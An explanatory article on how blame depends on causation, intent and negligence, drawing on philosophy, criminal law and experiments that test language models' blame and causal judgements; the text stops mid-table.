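# Causation, intent and negligence in how language models assign blame

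## What blame is and which facts it depends on

Blame is a negative response to a person for something bad that the person did or failed to prevent. People may keep it as a private judgement or express it through resentment, a rebuke or the end of a friendship. How much they blame someone depends on the size of the harm and on whether the person caused it, whether the person meant it, and whether more care would have prevented it, so the same injury, such as a broken leg, can lead to a great deal of blame or none.

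Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also assign blame when users describe a quarrel or an accident and ask who was at fault. Bad verdicts can do harm, such as when mental-health advice blames a victim or online moderation treats the victim as the offender (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*). To find out which facts affect a model's verdict, researchers have borrowed a method from psychology in which they change one fact in a short story and see whether the verdict changes.

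### Cause, responsibility, blame and punishment

The phrase "to blame" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for wrecking a harbour and a cat that is to blame for knocking over a vase. Forgiving the hurricane would make no sense, because "to blame" here means only causal responsibility, the extent to which something brought an outcome about. A person's causal responsibility is the contribution their act or omission made, whatever they knew or wanted.

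A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome when they are open to praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from causing the outcome, using the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion but may not be morally responsible for it, or at least may not be blameworthy. Young children also cause harm before they have the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

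A person can be morally responsible for something without deserving blame for it. A surgeon, for example, is responsible for the wound on a patient's abdomen but is justified in making it. Blameworthiness is how much blame someone deserves. Most philosophers think it depends on whether the person was able to reflect and decide, whether they had control over what happened, and whether they were innocently ignorant.

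People don't always blame someone who they think deserves it. A criminal, for example, can recognise that a partner has done something terrible and feel only admiration for the skill involved. People also sometimes keep blaming someone who they know does not deserve it. Because of such cases, some philosophers hold that blame requires an emotion such as anger or resentment as well as a judgement of wrongdoing. Experiments record only a blame judgement, which is the amount of blame that a person or model assigns, usually on a rating scale, so a model can give a rating of 6 out of 7 whether or not it feels any resentment.

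Punishment makes the offender worse off. It usually follows blame, but people can do either without the other. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychology, describes money games in which players cut the payoff of someone who treated them unfairly. They cut less when they could also send a note of disapproval.

Calling an act wrong is also different from blaming someone, since "wrong" describes the act and blame falls on the person. Malle argues that people use "wrong" mainly for intentional acts. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English, he found only one that described arguably unintentional behaviour. Blame also applies to accidents, and in several experiments it depended more on the outcome than judgements of wrongness did. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise hold that judgements of wrongness, blame and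 punishment differ in how much weight they give to the agent's mental state and to the outcome.

People do not always separate wrongness from blame. Two studies in Malle's review found much the same ratings for wrongness and blameworthiness. Malle suspects that some other awkward results arose because people answer a related question when the one they are asked does not fit the story. Someone asked how *wrong* an accident was, for example, may rate the blame instead. The wording of the question therefore matters a good deal, and a study that asks about wrongness may tell us little about blame.

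### Five cooks and the criminal law

One example can illustrate most of these distinctions. A guest tells a cook about a peanut allergy, the cook serves a dish that contains peanuts, and the guest falls ill. Only the cook's state of mind and how much care he or she took vary between versions of the story.

| Cook | What differs | Criminal-law term |
|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | Picks the dish in order to make the guest ill | Purpose |
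| Indifferent | Would rather the guest stayed well, but knows the dish will cause illness and serves it because nothing else is ready | Knowledge |
| Gambling | Suspects that there are peanuts in the sauce and serves it without finding out | Recklessness |
| Forgetful | Forgets to check the label, and the danger never comes to mind | Negligence |
| Misled | Checks the label, which wrongly lists no peanuts | None of the four; only strict liability could reach this cook |

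The four terms come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed it in 1962. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews the law of twenty-five US states whose rules on mental states show the code's influence. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, legislatures were meant to use the terms in place of words like "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning.

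A person causes a result, such as the guest's illness, *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. For the indifferent cook, the illness is a side effect, an outcome the cook foresees without aiming at it. *Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *Negligence* means failing to notice such a risk when one should have. The failure must be a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person, an imagined careful person, would take in the same situation.

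That last condition makes criminal negligence narrower than everyday negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. A forgetful cook who misses one label on a busy evening may be negligent in the everyday sense but not the criminal one.

The terms are ranked, and proof of a higher one satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so where a crime requires only recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose will also do. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, and negligence is not enough. Under this default, the gambling cook could be guilty and the forgetful cook could not, because only the gambling cook was aware of the danger.

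Strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, ranks below the Code's levels of culpability because it requires no guilty state of mind. The Code allows it for minor offences called violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

Researchers sometimes rank fault by other facts. For a mock-jury experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) ranked people who did not cause the harm lowest and people who caused it intentionally highest. It ranked people who caused the harm unintentionally between these two groups, according to whether they had a duty to prevent it, the capacity to prevent it, or both. The gambling cook and the forgetful cook could easily receive the same rank under this scheme.

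The English Court of Appeal considered a cook's liability for a customer's death in *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019). In December 2016, Megan Lee, aged 15, and a friend ordered a takeaway online, and the friend typed "nuts, prawns" in the comments box. Harun Rashid, whom the jury found to be the manager, saw the comment. There was no evidence that Kuddus, the owner, who was cooking that night, ever did. The food contained peanut protein, and Lee died two days later. A jury convicted both men of manslaughter, but the appeal judges quashed Kuddus's conviction. The test was whether a reasonable person with the knowledge available to him would have foreseen an obvious and serious risk of death, and he knew nothing of the allergy. He had also pleaded guilty to health-and-safety and food-safety offences, and the judges stressed that an owner without a proper allergen system would be guilty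 of those even if he never saw the order.

Mohammed Khalique Zaman, another restaurant owner, was convicted of gross negligence manslaughter, the same charge that Kuddus faced, after a customer with a peanut allergy died. He received a six-year sentence, according to Gough Square Chambers, and lost his appeal in 2017. According to the law firm Leigh Day's *Lawyer welcomes Court of Appeal decision in peanut allergy death case*, the trial judge found that Zaman had switched from almond to peanut powder to save money, well aware of the danger to allergic customers. On those findings, he knew the risk and took it, even though the offence is named for negligence. The name of an offence reflects the least that the prosecution must prove, and the defendant's actual state of mind may have been much worse.

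### How a vignette experiment works

A vignette is a short written story in which researchers change one fact at a time. To test whether people blame a cook more for forgetting than for being misled, they write two stories with the same guest, dish and illness, have people rate the cook's blame, and compare the average ratings. If nothing else differs and the researchers assign readers to the stories at random, the changed fact explains any difference between the averages, apart from sampling error.

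In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people from Britain and the United States read about a bank-account hack to which a human user and an AI system had each contributed. For each party, they answered separate questions about cause, blame and foreseeability, and about how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution. An attention check identified people who had not read the story properly.

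In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees only one version, so they can't tell which fact the researchers are varying. The groups must be large, though, because some people rate more harshly than others. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant sees every version. This requires fewer people, because a rater's harshness affects all their ratings and cancels out in the comparison. But it also makes the changed fact obvious. Someone who reads about the forgetful cook straight after the misled one may start to reason about what difference the label *ought* to make, and give a more considered answer than if they had read about the forgetful cook alone.

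The size of the gap needs a unit. Cohen's d divides the difference between two average ratings by the typical spread of ratings around their average, the standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. Statistical significance instead concerns whether a gap of the observed size could easily have arisen by chance, and with enough data even a trivial gap will be significant. Running a language model more times costs very little, so a significant result from a model means less than one from people.

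### Getting a judgement out of a language model

Researchers testing a model put the story, the question and the scale into the prompt, the text that the model receives. A typical prompt, from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes in one sentence a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, gives a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", and instructs the model to reply with the number alone. Other studies accept labels instead of numbers, such as the "no", "low", "medium" and "high" that Yu and colleagues offer.

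A model builds its reply out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers who can see these probabilities don't need the reply. They take the probabilities of the digits on the scale, rescale them to add up to one, and calculate the weighted average. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to blame ratings of 2, 3 and 4, its score for the cook is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. Many companies hide the probabilities, so researchers estimate them by sending the same prompt many times. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used 10 replies, and *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) used 20.

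These methods can give different results. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites earlier findings that first-token probabilities and forced choices can differ substantially from the same model's free answers. In its own set-up, where the model had to commit to a short action, probabilities and sampled answers agreed closely. Results can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models stories about negligence and asked about blame and punishment in separate prompts. Inducing "anger" in the models tended to raise both ratings when they could reason first. Without that step, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models.

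Researchers commonly use repeated runs of a model in place of human participants. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) ran eight published experiments on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b, usually with 100 runs each. Every run began with a clean history, and if the original experiment was within-subjects, the earlier questions and answers stayed in the model's context. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) compressed this within-subjects design into one prompt containing all three versions of a story, with an instruction to consider how much the added emotion changed the rating, which comes close to telling a participant the hypothesis.

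A hundred runs of a model are a poor substitute for a hundred people, because people differ in upbringing and temper, while the runs are repeated draws from one set of probabilities. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how often less likely answers come up, above its default because its answers otherwise hardly varied. Even so, in a story about a company chairman whose programme harms the environment, people's blame ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 had a standard deviation of 1.32, while the models' averaged 0.30. Since d divides a gap by the standard deviation, a two-point gap gives a d of about 1.5 for people and 6.7 for the models. The models' actual values of d, for blame in this story against praise in a version where the programme helps, ran from 1.58 to 11.06. Much of a huge d can come from the small spread, so it does not show that the changed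 fact affects a model's ratings more than people's, and it is safer to compare the gaps in scale points.

A model can still give different verdicts on the same story from one run to the next. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore first measured how often this happened with the original text. Missing answers are another problem. In one of Almeida and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 wrote prose every time instead of picking an option, so they left it out of the comparison.

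Researchers must also choose which people to compare the models with. Yu and colleagues' benchmark has 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader knows that workers are inside one of them and picks it anyway, and the questions ask how far each person should "be held responsible" and how far each should "be blamed". Two psychology experts provided the human answers, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both gave the same label. Grok-4.3, the best of 32 models, matched that label 58% of the time. This score measures agreement with two specialists on the cases they found clear and does not show that the specialists were right. The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. Malle notes that moral psychologists have almost given it up because it can mean cause, duty, mental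 capacity or deserved blame.

Even perfect agreement would not show how the model reached its ratings. Suppose a model gives the forgetful cook a 5 and the misled cook a 1. It may have worked out what each cook could have known, or it may have picked up from its training text that "forgot" tends to come before criticism and "mislabelled" before an excuse. To tell which, researchers need a story for which the two methods would give different ratings, such as one where the cook forgot to check a label that was wrong anyway. Asking the model to explain itself is not enough, since Almeida and colleagues point out that models have no special insight into their own workings. People are also unreliable at explaining their own thinking, which is why psychologists started using indirect experiments.

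Yu and colleagues also looked inside five small models, none larger than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training). They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the story from the model's internal activity. In the better models, the probes were close to 90% accurate on whether an agent had acted intentionally and whether the agent had a duty to prevent the harm, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may not use a fact in its answer even if a probe can detect it, so the researchers then shifted the activity along the direction each probe had found. In all five models, doing this for intention and duty at layers in the later half of the network changed both responsibility and blame in the expected way. It seldom had that effect when they did it for whether the agent could have prevented the outcome.

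That is better evidence about process than any rating, at least for small models. But "intention" in this work means only that the agent acted on purpose, whatever result they had in mind. All five cooks serve the dish on purpose, so the spiteful cook and the misled cook get the same label.

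## What it takes to be a cause, and to be more or less of one

Courts usually begin with the *but-for test*, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for the act. The guest would have stayed well if the cook had served something else, so under this test all five cooks caused the illness, including the one who read a wrong label. The philosopher David Lewis started from much the same idea. In the simple form of his theory, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

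The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a harm has a backup cause. Suppose two people each throw a stone at a window, the stones hit at the same moment, and either one would have broken the glass. If one person hadn't thrown, the window would still have broken, so neither throw passes the test. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case. During a siege in London, three police marksmen shot a drunk barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him without the others, so under the but-for test no marksman caused the death.

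One way to rescue the test is to describe the outcome more precisely. Without the first marksman, the barrister would not have died in exactly the way he did. Lagnado and colleagues object that what mattered in the siege was whether he died, not exactly how. With the more precise description, too many things also count as causes, since a gust of wind that moved a bullet by a millimetre would be a cause of the death.

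In *pre-emption*, one cause produces the effect before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test as well. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. A better account has to count both throwers as causes in the window example but only Suzy in this one.

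### Halpern and Pearl's answer

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes with a structural model. This is a list of variables, with equations that show how the value of one depends on the values of others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a small example in which Billy waits and throws only if Suzy doesn't. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

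Billy throws = 1 − Suzy throws

Bottle shatters = 1 if Suzy throws or Billy throws, otherwise 0

| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove Suzy's throw (but-for test) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove Suzy's throw and keep Billy at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would have broken anyway, so the but-for test doesn't count her throw as a cause. Halpern and Pearl remove Suzy's throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw was a cause.

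In the simplest of the definition's several versions, X is a cause of Y if both happened and changing X, while holding some set of other facts as they actually were, would have prevented Y. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous, so if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping it and sneezing doesn't count as a cause.

The same method works when Suzy and Billy both throw, provided the model includes whose rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit. If we remove Suzy's throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw, the bottle shatters whichever other facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

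A cruder model, with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, treats Suzy's and Billy's throws alike. Which throw counts as the cause therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes. Lagnado and colleagues accept this, but argue that once someone has chosen the variables, how they are related is a matter of fact. On their view, some disputes about what caused a harm are disputes about which variables belong in the model.

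Keeping facts fixed does not make either throw at the window a cause by itself, because both throws happened, and removing one while the other stays in place changes nothing. Under the simplest version, the cause is the pair of throws, and each throw is only part of it. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which introduced this version, notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. The older versions also allow *changes* to other facts. If the second person had not thrown, whether the window broke would have depended on the first throw, and the same is true with the throws swapped, so each throw is a cause by itself. An extra condition stops this looser rule from counting Billy's late rock as a cause.

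Nobody has shown that any version is the correct one, and Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that one is. Critics cited by Lagnado and colleagues object that philosophers have based these definitions on intuitions about a tiny share of the possible causal structures, and that adding variables to a simple model can create new problems. Researchers are still working on alternatives, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several, including one that defines a cause as a necessary member of a set of facts that together suffice for the outcome. In the window example, each throw is such a set by itself.

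### Degrees of responsibility and blame

If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, every voter is a cause of the victory on Halpern and Pearl's older definition, just as in a 6–5 vote. But each voter seems to matter more when the result is close. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), capture the difference with a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the agent. Someone who is not a cause has a degree of 0.

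In the 6–5 vote, the result already depends on each of the six majority voters, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before any one voter became decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree would be 1/501. Each marksman in the siege has a degree of 1/3, because the other two would have had to hold their fire for any one shot to be decisive.

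These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, since the six voters in the close vote each have a degree of 1, for a sum of six. Lagnado and colleagues compare this with the law, where a murderer's sentence is not reduced merely because others took part. The number measures how close the agent came to being decisive, so it measures only causal responsibility.

Suzy's degree also depends on the choice of model. When she and Billy both throw, her degree is 1 if the modeller may remove her throw while keeping Billy's rock from hitting. That situation is odd, since Billy has perfect aim and nothing is in his way. If the modeller rules it out, the nearest acceptable change is for Billy not to throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

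Chockler and Halpern's degree of *blame* depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation that the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought that situation was:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of situation × responsibility in that situation)

Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that he had blanks, he would have responsibility 1 and blame 0. If one of the others had been certain that he had the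 live bullets, he would have responsibility 0 and blame 1.

Someone who thinks the execution is wrong may severely blame each of the ten marksmen for joining in, since they all know that the prisoner will almost certainly die. The formula can still give each man a low number, because it measures only how much he expected his own shot to contribute.

The degree of blame also depends on whose beliefs go into the formula. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 given what the doctor actually believed, but high given what a competent doctor would have believed after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. The forgetful cook is in the same position, since the danger never came to mind but should have. The formula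 does not determine what the agent ought to have known, so anyone using it must decide that first.

The formula also ignores intention, as its inventors say. The spiteful cook and the indifferent cook get the same degree of blame because both expect the dish to make the guest ill, although only the spiteful cook wants that to happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later proposed a measure of blameworthiness that also depends on how burdensome the alternatives would have been for the agent.

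### When someone else acts later

A structural model treats a human decision like any other event, but the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that some decisions break the causal chain from an earlier wrongdoer. A later act does this if the second person acts freely, knows the relevant facts and means to bring the harm about. In one of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, the smoker caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it and the smoker did not.

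The but-for test gives a different result in the petrol case. Without the cigarette there would have been no flames, and without the petrol the flames would have gone out, so both people pass the test and have a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's rule. Hart and Honoré thought their principle described how people ordinarily use the word "cause". A critic can reply that it describes where people prefer to place the blame, and that the cigarette made the same physical contribution whether wind or petrol spread the fire.

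Cases of manipulation test the principle. Suppose a rival swaps the labels in the kitchen so that the cook unknowingly serves peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them. Because the cook doesn't know the relevant facts, the principle counts the rival as a cause of the guest's illness, which seems right. Now suppose that the rival, knowing the cook's temper, instead truthfully tells the cook that the guest once ruined the cook's brother and is allergic to peanuts. The cook serves peanuts out of revenge, as the rival hoped. This cook acts freely and knows what the dish will do, so on Hart and Honoré's principle the rival did not cause the illness, even though the rival planned it and it would not have happened otherwise.

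Hart and Honoré could answer that the rival gave the cook a reason to act, which they treated as a separate relation from causing harm and a separate ground for liability. Criminal law can also hold people liable for encouraging a crime without finding that they caused the harm. The rival would then still be liable, but, awkwardly, whether the rival counts as a cause would depend on whether the story told to the cook was true, even though the rival's plan and its success are the same either way. It may be simpler to say that both people caused the illness and then ask how the cook's choice affects each person's blame.

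"Freely" can also be hard to apply. In the shelling story from Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the general does not know about the workers, but the platoon leader and the soldier who receives the order do. If the soldier acts freely, his act breaks the causal chain. If obeying an order makes his act less than free, the platoon leader's informed choice breaks it instead, and the chain does not reach back to the general. Yu and colleagues count an act as involuntary if it results from authority, even without an explicit threat, which supports placing the break at the platoon leader.

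### The plants that nobody watered

A gardener agrees to water some plants, forgets, and the plants die. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, so the omission passes the but-for test. But they would also have lived if a neighbour or the prime minister had watered them, so everyone's failure to water them passes too. Chockler and Halpern's rule goes further and gives everyone a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one person could have saved the plants by watering them. Lagnado and colleagues note the same result for people who watch an attack that any one of them could stop, where the rule gives each onlooker full responsibility no matter how many are present.

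Some philosophers accept that everyone's omission was a cause and say people mention only the gardener's because the others are not worth mentioning. Helen Beebee, in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), denied that absences cause anything, though she allowed that they can help explain why something happened. Her view avoids blaming the prime minister's inaction for the dead plants, but it means that a parent who starves a child does not cause the child's death by failing to feed it.

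Many others say that norms determine which omissions count as causes. On this view, the gardener's failure to water the plants is a cause and the prime minister's is not, because only the gardener was supposed to water them. Sarah McGrath defended a view of this kind in *Causation by Omission* (2005). The norm can be moral or legal, but it can also be what usually happens or how something is supposed to work, which is why people say that a pump's failure to run caused a flood.

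Halpern (2008) reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. Because two situations can have the same equations while people disagree about their causes, Halpern concluded that causation must involve more than equations, and added information about what is normal. A possible situation helps to show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. For example, a situation in which the gardener waters the plants is normal enough, but one in which the prime minister waters them is not.

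The objection is that causation is supposed to be part of the world, whatever anyone has promised. Suppose the same plants dry out in the same sun in two gardens while a person sits indoors reading in each, and only one of the two had agreed to water the plants. It seems strange that this agreement should decide whether the person's reading indoors killed anything. The reasoning also risks being circular. If an omission counts as a cause only because it broke a duty, "you caused it" cannot be an independent reason for blame.

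A compromise is to define causal dependence broadly, without reference to norms, and use norms only to pick out the causes worth naming. That suits the study of blame better, because researchers can vary a person's duty while keeping the causal facts fixed. It also means that people's answers to "Did the gardener cause it?" may partly reflect their view of the gardener's duties.

Duty does not explain every such answer, however. In a benchmark story from *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025), Janet's job is to oil the machines in a factory, and she forgets one. Kate, who works in human resources, notices the problem and knows how to oil the machine but does nothing, and it breaks down. According to the benchmark, people say that Kate's omission caused the breakdown. She had no duty to oil the machine, so her knowing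 choice to do nothing seems to explain the answer.

### Do people follow the rule?

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) tested 1/(k+1) on 69 people. Each played ten rounds of a game with three computer players. Everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated figure, and participants then rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. In one version, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than 6. In another, it lost if any player was off by more than 2. In the third, it won if at least one player was exactly right.

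Suppose a round is lost if any player is off by more than 2, and the four players are off by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first two errors are each enough to lose the round, so correcting only one would not save it. The but-for test therefore gives every player 0. Chockler and Halpern's rule gives the first two players 1/2 each, or 5 on the ten-point scale, and the other two 0. A third model sets responsibility equal to the size of the error, giving 4, 3, 2 and 1.

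Chockler and Halpern's rule came closest to people's ratings, with a median correlation of 0.61, against 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. It was the best fit for 52 participants, and matching was the best fit for the other 17. But people also assigned more responsibility for larger errors even when the size of the error made no difference to the result. A player who was off by 4 got more blame than one who was off by 3, although either error would have lost the round.

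Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, ruled out a simpler explanation for the good fit, that people divide a fixed amount of blame among those who failed. They used teams whose players had unequal roles. In one game, players C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. Suppose A and two others fail. If C succeeds, only D's result has to change before the outcome depends on A, so A's degree is 1/2. If B succeeds, three results have to change, so A's degree is 1/4. Three players failed in both cases, but people blamed A more when C succeeded, as the rule predicts.

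The rule did less well when all four failed. It gives A and C equal responsibility, because two changes would make either decisive, but people blamed C more. C could become decisive in more ways, and Zultan and colleagues found across three experiments that the number of such ways affected blame.

Lagnado and colleagues then asked 40 people about similar teams and found a larger departure. When one success is enough to win and four players all fail, each could have saved the team, so each has a degree of 1. When every player must succeed and four fail, each has a degree of only 1/4. Yet people held a player *more* responsible in the second case. The researchers attribute this to people also considering a player's criticality, meaning how important the player was before anyone acted. A player who must succeed is more critical than one whose teammates could do the same job. When criticality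 stayed the same, people did hold players more responsible if the result depended on them.

The rule therefore predicts part of what people do, but people also add something like an expectation of duty. A later paper by the same researchers, *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023), closely links judgements of criticality to thinking about responsibility. All of this comes from games in which every player wanted to win and losing hurt nobody, so the ratings provide little evidence about cases in which a player meant to do harm.

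### Testing language models on the same cases

Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested chatbots on philosophers' puzzles about causation without the stories. Each prompt labelled events with letters and listed which events would bring about or block which others. The task was to determine whether the last event happened and what caused it. The 25 puzzles included pre-emption, omissions and *double prevention*, in which one event stops something that would have stopped the outcome.

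GPT-3.5 found the right causes in one puzzle. Later models did better, but the comparison is rough because the researchers told the three newest models to answer briefly and name only the earliest causes, and did not give GPT-4 these instructions.

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
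| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-4 solved the basic pre-emption puzzle, naming the event that caused the outcome and leaving out the blocked backup. Some of its errors had little to do with philosophy. In one double-prevention puzzle, the outcome would happen unless F happened. GPT-4 correctly worked out that F did not happen, but then gave that as the reason the outcome did not happen.

The test was small and had no human participants. The researchers based the correct answers on experts' published intuitions where these existed, and otherwise on their own. They devised a new definition of cause to fit all of these answers. A model that disagreed with the answer key on a contested puzzle was not necessarily wrong.

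Zhang and colleagues used everyday stories and instead counted the majority's answer as correct. They had GPT-4o rewrite stories from published experiments in new settings to produce a benchmark of 1,093 stories, each with a question about whether one event caused another. Without help, nine models released between 2023 and early 2025 scored from 55% to 65%. The two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, scored lowest, at 55% and 57%. Four people who answered a sample of 100 questions averaged about 66%.

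The researchers then broke the task into steps. Each model listed the events and judged whether each was a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, whether it was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. A fixed set of rules turned these judgements into a yes or no answer. Scores rose to between 65% and 72%, and the two reasoning models gained the most, more than 12 points each.

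That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues had used the same rules to check that the annotations of the rewritten stories led to the expected answers, so the benchmark and the method suit each other by design. The rewritten stories also kept the original majority's answers, and no new group of people judged them. The human average is low partly because a 51–49 split counts as a firm yes or no, so almost half the people in such a case are counted as wrong. GPT-4, which scored highest with the rules, seemed to rely mostly on the but-for test of whether an event was necessary for the outcome. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was a shortcut.

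*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) presents a newer benchmark that also includes but-for and pre-emption questions, but its answers come from Pearl's formal theory instead of a majority vote. The two standards can conflict. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the correct answer is "no" for some events that meet Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, because people would not call them causes. A model that applied the definition perfectly would be marked wrong on those stories.

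## Why one cause is singled out among several

A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a lit match, so both pass the but-for test, but people asked what caused the fire will name the match. Psychologists call it *causal selection* when people pick out one of several necessary factors as the cause. People tend to pick whatever was unusual or against the rules.

The standard example comes from Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message and has no pens left. The shortage would not have happened if either of them had not taken a pen, yet people tend to say that the professor caused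 it.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe studies that varied the story. If professors may take pens too, people are much less inclined to call Professor Smith the cause. In another version, professors always take pens despite the rule against it, and assistants never do. People still tend to name the professor as the cause, even though the assistant's act is now the unusual one. In stories about abortion and euthanasia, people who disagreed about whether an act was wrong also disagreed about what it had caused.

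These stories involve a *prescriptive norm*, which concerns what should happen. Breaking a *statistical norm*, which concerns what usually happens, has a similar effect. If oxygen were rarely present and people struck matches all day, the oxygen would seem to be the cause of a fire.

People may also see an event as less of a cause because a different event was unusual. Suppose Alex wins a game only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. The coin lands heads, the dice total 12, and Alex wins. People are less willing to say that Alex won because of the coin if the set number was 11 than if it was 2.

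### When the rule-breaker counts as less of a cause

Icard and colleagues explain these findings by how people imagine alternatives. To judge whether an event C caused an outcome, people sometimes imagine that C did not happen and check whether the outcome disappears, which tests whether C was *necessary*. At other times they imagine that C did happen, let the other circumstances vary, and check whether the outcome still follows, which tests whether C was *sufficient*. People imagine normal events more readily than abnormal ones, so the normality of C affects which test they run more often:

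causal strength of C = (chance of imagining C absent × necessity) + (chance of imagining C present × sufficiency)

Suppose Billy and Suzy both acted, and each act was a possible cause of an outcome. Let b be the chance that someone imagines Billy acting as he did, and s the same chance for Suzy. If the outcome needed both acts, Billy's was necessary but was sufficient only if Suzy also acted, so its causal strength is (1 − b) + b × s. If either act was enough, Billy's was sufficient but not necessary, because Suzy's alone would have produced the outcome, so its causal strength is b.

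Suppose that the chance is 0.8 for an act that follows the rules and 0.2 for one that breaks them. The formula gives Billy these scores:

| | Both acts needed | Either act enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rules | 0.84 | 0.80 |
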